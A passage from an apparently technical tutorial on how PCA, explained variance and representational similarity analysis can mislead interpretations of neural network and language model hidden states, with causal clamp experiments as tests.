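Forgetting has a larger effect. If the state loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its value at each step before the random step is added, it behaves like a random walk for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, or about 50 for $\alpha$ = 0.01 and 5 for $\alpha$ = 0.1. After that, it moves around at a nearly constant distance from the centre, and the variance spreads over more components. In runs of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found the usual curves almost unchanged at $\alpha$ = 0.0001 and unrecognizable at 0.1. The curves are therefore most likely in a network whose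 memory is long compared with the run.

They were originally interested in plots of a network's weights during training, in which other researchers had noticed that two components explain most of the variance. They recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and found that the paths closely resembled a random walk, except that the first component was larger. So the low dimension of a training path is weak evidence that training explores only a few directions.

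### One run or many

In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, two components explain 77.0% of the variance over 513 states of a maze solver. A random walk of that length would give 76.0%. The random-walk result requires many more dimensions than steps, and the solver's state has 115,200 coordinates in this plot. The 77.0% alone is therefore no evidence that the solver's path is unusually flat. The paper doesn't claim that it is, and uses PCA only to display the path.

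The matching percentage doesn't mean the solver moves at random, either. Its updates contained no noise in this run, and its path goes around a loop repeatedly, whereas a random walk follows its arc once.

Pooling many independent trials largely removes the random-walk effect. If 128 units each followed an independent random walk for 100 steps, a single trial would show something close to the arc, but each trial would move in different directions. With enough trials, each direction in state space would receive 1/128 of the variance, and the first two components together would hold about 1.6%.

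Voigts and colleagues fitted their principal components to many varied training trials, so a random walk is a poor explanation for the separate regions in their plot of the circular-track network. Fitting components to trial averages is riskier, because averaging reduces many trials to one smooth path per condition.

### Shifts and phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, identified shifts in time or space and smoothness as two common properties of data that produce wave-shaped components. Data are shifted in time when, for example, the same response occurs earlier in some rows of a table than in others. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one vector, shifted each by a random amount and applied PCA. The leading components were close to sine and cosine waves. These waves reflect the shifting and would appear for almost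 any starting vector.

Small shifts have a more specific effect, which Kobak and colleagues worked out for neurons recorded in different sessions. Suppose every neuron $i$ follows the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$ with its own weight $a_i$. The activity then lies along one direction in state space, and PCA finds one component. But if an animal responds slightly earlier in some sessions than in others, each neuron's signal has its own small shift $\tau_i$. A Taylor expansion gives

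$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

The added term has its own pattern across neurons, $a_i\tau_i$, and its own time course, the derivative $z'(t)$. PCA therefore finds a second component that rises and then falls below zero, although the neurons carry only one signal. Larger shifts add a second-derivative term and further components.

Suppose $z$ is a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 200 ms, all the weights are equal, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 50 ms. The derivative component then has about 1/32 of the first component's variance. Doubling the shifts raises this to about 1/8.

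In the vibration task, Kobak and colleagues found that the second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and they considered both likely to be artefacts. Demixed PCA doesn't prevent such artefacts, because they depend on the decision just as the real component does.

An analyst can record all the units of an artificial network at once, so any time shift between units is a real delay in the network, and the derivative component reflects that delay. The component still isn't a second task variable, and calling it something like "decision onset" would be a mistake without further evidence.

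*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, calls such patterns "hallucinated structure". It compares PCA to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and discards fast ones. Many different signals look alike after low-pass filtering, and for the same reason many different datasets have similar leading components. For instance, PCA of photographs yields waves because nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness. The commentary illustrates how little the components can reveal with three sets of points that have the same principal components: one Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

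More elaborate methods don't necessarily solve the problem. Dyer and Kording recommend models that better match how the data arose, but warn that flexible models can fit chance patterns in the data. They note that jPCA can find rotation where none exists. This is unsurprising, since smooth data often yield two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and plotting one against the other gives a rotation.

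The order of the components, like their shape, is not specific to one kind of data. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* reports that components with more variance changed more slowly across 29 sets of brain recordings, as its theory predicts. The principal components of a single random walk have the same order, so the order alone is weak support for any particular theory of the brain.

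### Months, years and places in language models

Not every such curve is an artefact. In language models, similar curves for months, years and places come from a real regularity in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) predicted their shapes from counts of which words occur near each other.

They started with word embedding models, which assign each word a fixed vector. Training makes the inner product of two vectors approximate how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. With $P_{ij}$ for the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ for their separate probabilities, the target is

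$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they occur together twice as often.

The prediction then takes three steps:

1. In English Wikipedia, the value of $M_{ij}$ for two months depends mainly on the time between them. January is to March roughly as June is to August. The same holds for years.
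2. The inner products of the word vectors therefore depend only on separation, which is the condition for wave-shaped components.
3. Months wrap around and years don't. The months should form a closed loop made of whole cycles, and the years an open curve whose components don't complete whole cycles.

For both months and years, $M_{ij}$ falls off roughly exponentially with separation. If the decay length is $\sigma$, the variance of the component for a wave of frequency $k$ is proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. At high frequencies, the variance falls as $1/k^2$, as it does for a random walk.

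Karkada and colleagues estimated the free parameters from the text statistics, not from the vectors they wanted to explain. The predicted curves matched word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves agreed well, but the absolute sizes usually did not, because real word counts violate a simplifying assumption of the theory.

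For places, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states. The leading components vary slowly across the map, though they aren't exact waves because the states are unevenly spaced. Gemma's first component was an exception. It separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and they left it out of the comparison.

### Reading a coordinate from the waves

A linear decoder can still recover the year or location easily, even though the vectors lie on a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Each added wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved that with $r$ components, the squared error of the best linear decoder shrinks at least as fast as $1/r$ for a coordinate such as time and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a position on a map. The proof assumes evenly spaced points and an order that wraps around.

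They tested this on the years 1900 to 2020 by fitting decoders to 60 randomly chosen years and measuring the error on 60 others. The error on the training years fell as predicted, but the test error had a peak at 60 components, where an unpenalized decoder has just enough weights to fit every training year exactly.

Successful decoding adds little to the evidence from the curve, because any smooth open path allows it. In the random walk, the first component alone predicts elapsed time with an R² of 0.986:

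$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

An analyst who found this in a hidden state might mistakenly report that the network tracks time. A decoder fitted to the first walk would fail on a second, because the second walk would move in different directions.

### Three claims about a curve

A report that "the network represents months as a circle" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

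**The curve is in the data.** An analyst can check this claim against the text or the inputs, without a network. Karkada and colleagues' counts are strong evidence for it. The researchers also set $M_{ij}$ to 0 for every pair of months, to test whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary.

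The circle remains because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' order comes from the words around them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Removing the months' counts with each other has little effect on the circle because it changes only 12 × 12 entries, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words.

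An untrained language model assigns unrelated random vectors to the names of the months, so a circle in the right order has to come from training. The match between Gemma's hidden states and the text statistics also supports this. The model seems to do more than copy word counts. "May" fits the circle poorly in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle in Gemma becomes rounder from layer to layer.

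The same conclusion would need more evidence for a recurrent network that receives smooth inputs, because even random recurrent weights turn a smooth input into a smooth path.

Neither the text statistics nor the match with Gemma supports the claim that the network computes with the curve. A word embedding model also contains the circle, but it is only a table of vectors and performs no computation. Karkada and colleagues cite other work for the claim that language models use such curves, including the character-counting experiments, which changed the hidden state directly.

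The word "artefact" suits only some of these cases. It applies when someone infers from wave-shaped components that a system oscillates. The seasonal circle, however, is a real property of text that PCA displays accurately. The waves in the components for years fall in between, because the order of the years is real but nothing in history rises and falls with those periods.

### Turning points

When a path forms an arc, its second component has a turning point. In a plain random walk, this turn comes halfway through regardless of what happens there, so a turn at the midpoint of a run is not evidence that something changed then.

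But a turning point can mark a real stage. Consider a random walk of 100 steps in which the first 20 steps are each four times as long as the other 80. Solving the equation for the scores with these uneven steps puts the turn at step 20, where the walk slows down. The shares of variance remain 61%, 15% and 7%, so the change can't be detected from them. The turn comes halfway along the path's length, since both parts of the walk are equally long (20 × 4 = 80 × 1). The first component tracks distance along the path rather than the number of steps.

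A turn far from the midpoint is therefore a reason to check whether the states' rate of change varies, which the analyst can do by plotting the distance between successive states in the full state space. Calling such a change a meaningful stage requires independent evidence, such as a jump in accuracy at the same step.

Departures from a smooth curve can be just as informative. Karkada and colleagues' curves for years have kinks at the two world wars, which smoothness alone would not produce. Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they don't relate to their neighbours as other years do.

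### Checks for a suspicious shape

Holding out data does not test whether the waves come from smoothness alone, because PCA will find the same waves in held-out states that are equally smooth. A useful comparison changes something other than which states are sampled.

**Null data with the same smoothness.** Shuffling the time steps makes a poor comparison, because it destroys the smoothness, as it does in parallel analysis. A better method is to shuffle the steps between states:

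1. Subtract each hidden state from the next to get a list of step vectors.
2. Put these vectors in random order and add them up again from the original starting state.
3. Apply PCA to the new path and compute the same statistic, such as the share of two components or the strength of rotation.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the original value with the results.

The new paths have the same step lengths, starting point and end point as the original, but no cycles or stages. If successive steps resemble each other, shuffling single steps makes the path too rough, so it is better to shuffle blocks of consecutive steps. A shuffled path can drift outside the range from −1 to 1 that tanh units allow. In that case, a random walk with forgetting is more realistic, with $\alpha$ chosen to match how quickly the network's states become unrelated.

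Other simulated signals can serve the same purpose. Harris, for example, simulated slowly varying neurons by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to firing rates that changed at random times. The choice of signal matters because a result that is unusual compared with one kind of smooth data can be ordinary compared with another.

**Untrained networks.** An untrained network can serve as a control for shapes, as it does for decoders. On the circular track, an untrained network that forgets slowly could produce arcs within a trial, but there is no reason to expect its states from different trials to fall on one common ring ordered by position.

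An explanation of a shape in a PCA plot should predict something that smoothness alone would not produce. If a path really is a cycle, the state should return close to its earlier values after each period in the full state space, not just in the plot. In a random walk, by contrast, the distance between two states keeps growing with the time between them.

If a ring represents position, two visits to the same place should produce similar hidden states, however far apart in time they are, and the states should move back around the ring when the animal turns back. In the circular-track network after the second landmark, the angle around the ring follows the position estimate as the animal speeds up, slows down and turns back. A path that was only smooth in time would not follow these reversals from one trial to the next.

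## Explained variance and importance

A component can reflect real structure in the hidden states, and not just smoothness, and still contribute little to what the network does. Many analyses nevertheless use explained variance as a measure of importance:

1. This component, or this task variable, explains most of the variance in the hidden states.
2. What varies most matters most to the network.
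3. It is therefore the network's main computation.

PCA or a regression can show that a component explains much of the variance in a network's hidden states, but it is an assumption that the component is therefore important to the output. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated components with variances of 9 and 1 and output weights of 0.1 and 1. The components contribute 0.1² × 9 = 0.09 and 1² × 1 = 1 to the output's variance, so the component with 90% of the hidden variance supplies only about 8% of the output variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) expresses importance as variance times sensitivity, and PCA measures only the variance. In this example, sensitivity is the squared output weight.

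### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two features of a list of 0s and 1s:

$$\text{easy} = A, \qquad \text{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was 1 if the sum of four other inputs was odd, so flipping any of the four changed the feature's value, and no single input was correlated with it. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were independent, and each was 1 in half the examples.

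In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained feedforward networks to compute two features, one easy and one hard. The networks had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and a separate output for each feature that depended on a weighted sum of those 64 activations. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new examples. But when the researchers regressed these activations on each feature, the easy one explained over 50% of the activations' total variance and the hard one only about 5%.

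A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. The hard feature appeared on the third component. Each additional easy feature in the task moved it one component later, so with four easy features it was on the sixth. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a network after keeping only the leading components of its states. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

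Looking at single units doesn't solve the problem. Most units that carried information about the hard feature varied even more with the easy one, so an analyst who labels each unit by its best predictor would rarely label one "hard".

The network uses both features. For each one, the researchers computed the difference between the average states with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. This flipped the network's answers for that feature and, unless the change was extremely large, did not affect its answers for the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change. For a yes-or-no feature that is present half the time, the explained variance is $(d/2)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the two average states. A feature that explains ten times the variance therefore has only √10, or about 3.2, times the distance, and larger output weights can compensate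 for the other feature's shorter distance.

### Why the easy feature takes more variance

The order of learning is one cause of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterward, especially while they were learning the hard one. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still had more variance at the end of training.

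The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), which a network can compute as OR minus AND, or as "only X" plus "only Y":

| X, Y | OR | AND | Only X | Only Y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OR and AND don't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), and "only X" and "only Y" don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), so neither pair can be converted into the other. In both pairs, XOR explains only a third of the variance, even though the two units are just intermediate steps in computing it. A unit that copies an input has no intermediate steps, and the input explains all of its variance.

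To account for these steps, Lampinen and colleagues regressed the activations on all 16 patterns of the four hard inputs instead of on the final answer. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features at once, but it vanished and sometimes reversed slightly in networks that had learned the hard feature first. The two causes therefore explain the imbalance in these networks only together.

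Features present in 10% of examples also had less variance than equally difficult features present in half. Part of this difference comes from sampling alone, as with the two rings. For a fixed distance between the average states, the rare feature has 36% of the common one's variance. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to have more variance than those it output later.

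The easy feature does not always account for more variance than the hard one. In ResNets, a common type of image classifier, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. With some optimizers, dropout, which switches off random units during training, also led to slightly more variance for the hard feature. Networks of tanh units, like the circular-track network, showed the usual imbalance but with somewhat smaller gaps. Because the imbalance varies in both size and direction, an analyst cannot apply a general correction.

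### Networks that look alike

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers give two networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, and correlate the two sets of distances.

Suppose a network's states encode only the easy and the hard feature, and the easy feature has 10 times the variance of the hard one. A difference in the easy feature then adds 10 units to the squared distance between two states, and a difference in the hard feature adds 1. These squared distances correlate at 10/√101 = 0.995 with those of a network that encodes only the easy feature, and at 1/√101 = 0.10 with those of a network that encodes only the hard one. If the variances were equal, both correlations would be 0.71.

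A trained network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same two hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features, even though the latter could not do the hard tasks at all. Cosine distance, which depends on the angle between states and not on their length, gave similar results.

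Comparisons between models and brains may have a related problem. Researchers often measure how accurately one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat that accuracy as the best a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that two brains could compute the same feature in incompatible ways. Neither brain's activity would then predict the part of the other's that reflects the feature, so a model could reach the supposed limit without computing it.

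### Which analyses depend on scale

Multiplying one unit's activations by 10 doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalized linear decoder, because the unit's fitted weight falls to a tenth. This rescaling does affect PCA and distances between states. Rotating the axes of the state space affects a different set of analyses.

| Analysis | Rotating the axes | Rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|
| PCA: share of variance per component | Unchanged | Changes |
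| RSA with Euclidean distances | Unchanged | Changes |
| RSA with correlation distances | Changes | Changes |
| Linear decoder without a penalty | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Linear decoder with a ridge penalty | Unchanged | Changes |

A ridge penalty makes the decoder depend on scale because low-variance directions need large weights.

In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA) chose the correct model from a pair. In each simulation, they generated responses to 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features and built a rival model by replacing five of those features. When the response was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, regression was correct 94.2% of the time and RSA with correlation distances 91.6%.

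Next, they whitened each model's features by rescaling the principal components to equal variance. This left the accuracy of regression unchanged but lowered the accuracy of RSA in all three kinds of simulation. In one, RSA with Euclidean distances was little better than guessing.

Even features that had no effect on the response could reduce the accuracy of RSA. The weighted-sum simulation had 10 such features out of 20. Gao and colleagues raised the correlation among these 10 from 0.2 to 0.8, which increased the variance along their shared direction from 2.8 to 8.2. Regression was still correct 93.8% of the time, but the accuracy of RSA with correlation distances fell to 76.1%.

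These simulations rescaled a model's features, but the same algebra applies to the hidden states of a trained network. Regression was not always better in the simulations. When the response depended on distances between stimuli and levelled off at the extremes, RSA with correlation distances was correct 99.0% of the time and regression 95.9%.

Ignoring scale altogether creates another problem. In the last hidden layer of the network with an easy and a hard feature, the outputs depend on only two of the 64 directions. An analysis that weights all directions equally, as whitening does, therefore mostly reflects the 62 that don't affect the outputs.

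### One component that hides the rest

In language models, a single component can account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first component holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models it studied. This component reflects massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at certain tokens. These values make attention heads focus on those tokens, and removing the weights that produce them can severely damage a model. However, the values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, so they carry little information about its content.

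Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. If the first component holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the components after the first hold only about 0.0011 of the total variance ($1-w$). The autoencoder reconstructed the first component almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variance in the rest. It still scored 99.96% on explained variance, because the variance it missed was only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, of the total. A separate score for everything outside the first component would reveal the poor reconstruction there.

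Salfati projected GPT-2's 768-dimensional hidden states in blocks 3 to 8 onto their high-variance components, discarding the rest. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better).

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | 99% | 524 |
| 256 | 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

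Removing 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. These percentages can be misleading. Delisle and Tan found that a single component holds 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, so keeping "95% of the variance" may preserve very little of what varies with the text.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts and steering models, though it can beat sparse autoencoders at locating where a model processes something.

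### A unit with almost no variance

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated rooms. They used decision trees to predict an agent's distance from its starting point based on its recurrent units, and ranked the units with a form of Shapley averaging. The top-ranked unit, number 311, had a variance of only 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ (a standard deviation of 0.00007).

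A decision tree splits each unit's values at a threshold, so it can use a difference of 0.00007 as easily as one of 0.7. Such a small signal would be much harder for the agent to use, because a connection would need a weight of about 1,400 for one standard deviation of unit 311 to change another unit's input by 0.1.

The unit's tiny changes might be informative, but Dwivedi and colleagues also suggest the trees may be combining it with other units. For example, unit 406, which follows the distance to the target, ranked 11th for predicting the distance from the start.

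The ablation experiment doesn't settle the question. Removing the 50 units that best predicted distance from the start brought the success rate almost to zero. But six of those units were also among the 50 best predictors of distance to the target, and removing only those six also reduced the success rate drastically. The experiment removed each unit by fixing it at its average, which changes almost nothing for a unit that is already nearly constant. The high rank of unit 311 is therefore very weak evidence that the agent uses it.

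### Components that track activation strength

Even when two components explain nearly all the variance, they may not isolate what the network is computing. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The units in the first layer form groups, and each group responds to the numbers as waves of one frequency. For the slowest wave, each number corresponds to an angle $\theta$ on a circle with 59 evenly spaced points.

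In three of the four architectures, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, measured before the activation function. Up to a rotation and a change of scale, the scores for numbers $a$ and $b$ are

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b) = 2\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

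The direction from the centre depends on $a + b$, but the distance depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. The distance is 2 if the numbers are equal and only 0.05 if they are 29 apart, almost opposite each other on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the components encode activation strength, or how strongly the group responds. This strength varies with the gap, although the correct answer does not depend on the gap.

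A regression would be even more misleading. Among all pairs with the same sum, the cosines and sines average to zero. A regression with a separate column for each of the 59 possible answers therefore explains none of the variance in these two components, while $a$ and $b$ explain half each. The sum can influence average activity only after a nonlinear step, such as the activation function. An analyst who ranked task variables by explained variance before that step would conclude that the sum is irrelevant to the network, even though the network is computing it.

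### Is the imbalance a bias?

The imbalance between easy and hard features is arguably not a bias. Copying an input and checking whether a sum is odd are different computations, so it is unsurprising that they produce different activity. The difference also has real effects, since flipping the hard feature takes a smaller change to the hidden state than flipping the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the imbalance still biases the conclusions people draw. Whatever causes the imbalance, it leads people who use PCA and RSA to pay more attention to some of the features a network uses than to others.

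This reply is a convincing argument against ranking features by variance, but it doesn't make variance meaningless. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. High variance can therefore affect which features later learning relies on.

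The high-variance feature in their networks was also part of the computation, but it would be a mistake to assume that it was the only part. On the circular track, the states leading to landmarks a and b happen to separate in the first three components. If they had separated only in the tenth, the network could have been just as accurate, but a plot of the first three would have shown one region instead of two.

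### Computing on encrypted numbers

In principle, someone could observe a network's pattern of activity and learn nothing about its computation. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

A toy version works with single digits and ignores tens. Adding the secret random keys 7 and 5 to the digits 3 and 4 encrypts them as 0 and 9, which sum to 9. Subtracting both keys gives −3, which is equivalent to 7 when tens are ignored, the correct sum of 3 and 4. If the keys are new and random each time, every encrypted digit is equally likely whatever the original was. PCA would find no structure in the encrypted digits, and no decoder could recover the originals without the keys.

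This toy scheme can only add. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any combination of additions and multiplications, and decrypting the result of any step gives the result of the corresponding step in the original computation.

Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute systematically without any readable code, but it is not evidence that trained networks do so. It is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler codes. A network with unencrypted inputs and outputs would also have to do the decryption itself, so its weights or hidden state would contain the means of decoding its activity.

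A linear decoder can recover the circular-track network's position estimate, because a decoder with the network's own output weights recovers everything the output layer receives. Other information that the network stores for later use, such as the distance travelled since the first landmark, doesn't have to be linearly decodable.

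## Testing whether the network uses what a projection shows

Saying that a network represents position can mean that a decoder can recover position from the hidden state, that position determines how the states are arranged, or that the network's behaviour depends on this arrangement. Accurate decoding on held-out trials shows that position is recoverable. A ring on which neighbouring states correspond to neighbouring places is good evidence that position determines the arrangement. Neither result shows that the network uses the ring. In Low and colleagues' network, for example, 246 of the 248 dimensions have no direct effect on the position output, and a ring could lie entirely within them.

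To test whether a network uses what a projection shows, an experimenter changes the hidden state while the network runs and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues did this by replacing one character count with another, and Langdon and Engel did something similar by weakening chosen connections.

### Keeping components and fixing components

A sufficiency test lets some principal components vary, holds the others at their averages and measures whether the network can still do the task. A necessity test holds one component fixed and lets the rest vary. If performance falls, the network needed that component to vary.

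A component can pass one test and fail the other. If two components each fully encode position and the network can use either, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Both are necessary, but neither is sufficient, if the network needs position from one and speed from the other.

Both tests run PCA backwards. The experimenter changes some of the component scores to get $q'$, then converts them back into activations, with all the components as the columns of $V$:

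$$h' = \bar h + Vq'$$

In the earlier two-unit example, a state 3 above average on unit 1 and 1 above average on unit 2 scored 2.83 on the first component and 1.41 on the second. Setting the second score to zero gives a state 2 above average on both units. Setting the first score to zero instead gives a state 1 above average on unit 1 and 1 below average on unit 2. Fixing the score on a single component therefore usually changes many units.

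On the circular track, an experimenter could swap only the three plotted components between two runs with the same current inputs, one about to reach landmark a and the other about to reach b. If the position estimate then jumps to the wrong landmark, those components carry enough of the memory to determine the estimate. Replacing the whole hidden state would be uninformative, because it contains all of the recurrent network's memory.

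### An agent that must stop at a hidden reward

Hawes and Nolan trained an agent on a straight track 200 units long, with a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step the agent either stops or goes forward by a random distance, and it earns a reward by stopping in the zone. On half the trials, an input signals when the agent is in the zone. The other half are uncued, so the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speed inputs. It still stopped in the right place when the speeds were half or twice those in training, so it wasn't just counting steps.

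The most closely examined network has 512 rectified units. After training, its hidden states trace a loop in the plane of the first two principal components, and position on the loop follows the agent's position on the track. A decoder can recover the agent's position from these two components alone. The third component mostly reflects speed.

Their intervention, the low-dimensional activity clamp, repeats four steps throughout a run:

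1. Subtract the average state and compute the component scores.
2. Set the chosen scores to chosen values.
3. Convert the scores back into 512 activations and add the average state.
4. Pass these activations both to the layers that choose the action and to the network's next update.

The last step lets the clamp affect memory as well as the current action. If the altered activations went only to the action layers, the network would keep tracking position normally.

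| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the first 4 components | Tracks location, but collects fewer rewards |
| Keep the first 15 | More than 99% of rewards at familiar speeds |
| Keep more than 35 | More than 99% of rewards at unfamiliar speeds |
| Fix component 1, 2 or 4 | Impairs both location decoding and performance |
| Fix component 3 | Matters only at unfamiliar speeds |
| Fix component 6 | Barely affects location decoding, but cuts uncued performance by 93% |

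The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, so an analyst who looked only at the largest components would probably skip it. When this component is fixed, a decoder can still recover the agent's location, but the agent mostly fails to collect the uncued reward, so the network can no longer use the location information properly. Hawes and Nolan suggest that higher components contribute to other parts of the computation that produces correct behaviour, though they do not identify what the sixth one does.

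### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The result of a sufficiency test applies only to the conditions tested. Fifteen components were enough at the training speeds, but the agent needed more than twice as many at new speeds.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in small transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified the vectors that the second attention layer compares, by projecting them onto their leading directions.

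The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, while the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading dimensions seem to capture coarse features that are enough for easier strings, such as whether the depth is odd or even.

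The gap also appeared in models trained to complete Java code. Friedman and colleagues reduced one attention head at a time to 16 of its 64 dimensions. Simplifying one head lowered agreement with the original model on words that had already appeared in the same function, to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in programming languages the model was not trained on. This head appears to copy earlier text, which requires more precise information than predicting a space or a common keyword.

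Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test on brackets, Friedman and colleagues forced the attention layer to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the simplified model slightly outperformed the original. The original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread some over wrong ones, and the simplification removed this source of error.

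Fitting the components to more varied data might reduce the gap, but would not necessarily remove it. A feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs can have little variance even when the data include that feature, as the imbalance between easy and hard features shows.

### States that the network never visits

A clamp can impair behaviour simply by putting the network into an impossible state. In the two-unit example, setting the first score to zero left unit 2's activation 1 below its average. If that average were 0.5, the activation would become −0.5, which a rectified unit can never produce. When the states form a ring, setting both scores to zero puts the state at the centre, where no real state lies.

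Checking each coordinate separately can miss that an intervention has moved a state away from those the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which the normal states lie on a circle of radius $r$. Replacing the second coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with that of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre, although both coordinates have ordinary values. They also measured such departures for three common interventions on language models.

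Grant and colleagues point out that an unnatural state can be harmless. If it differs from natural states only in directions that have no effect on later computation, the output can't change. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that natural states don't. Whether it does harm also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the output can still alter an intermediate layer that someone wants to explain.

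Hawes and Nolan checked for this problem with the sixth component fixed. The path of the hidden states stayed on the original manifold, and individual units stayed within their usual ranges. For comparison, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which cut rewards to 12.8% and drove the states far from the manifold. Their check can therefore detect a network that has left its normal range, and its result is good evidence that fixing the sixth component did not cause a general breakdown.

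### Moving the agent's internal position

A drop in performance is fairly weak evidence about what a component does, because many kinds of damage can stop an agent from finding a reward. Predicting a specific new behaviour is more informative. Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at their values for one place on the track, regardless of the agent's real position, and repeated this for 100 places.

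The agent ran the whole track without stopping when the clamped values corresponded to a place far from the reward zone, and stopped all along the track when they corresponded to a place in the zone or just before it. One would expect both behaviours if the agent used its place on the loop to decide when to stop.

The clamp also affected cued trials, where the cue made the agent stop only when the clamped values corresponded to places near the reward zone. The cue therefore did not fully override the internal position. This would be hard to show with a regression on ordinary cued trials, because the cue and the internal position normally agree.

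This is strong evidence that the agent uses the first two components, which were not chosen for their effect on behaviour. But the check with the sixth component does not fully cover this experiment. Holding the loop position still for a whole run is a larger change, because the network keeps receiving speed inputs that would normally change that position.

### Weak connections that correct errors

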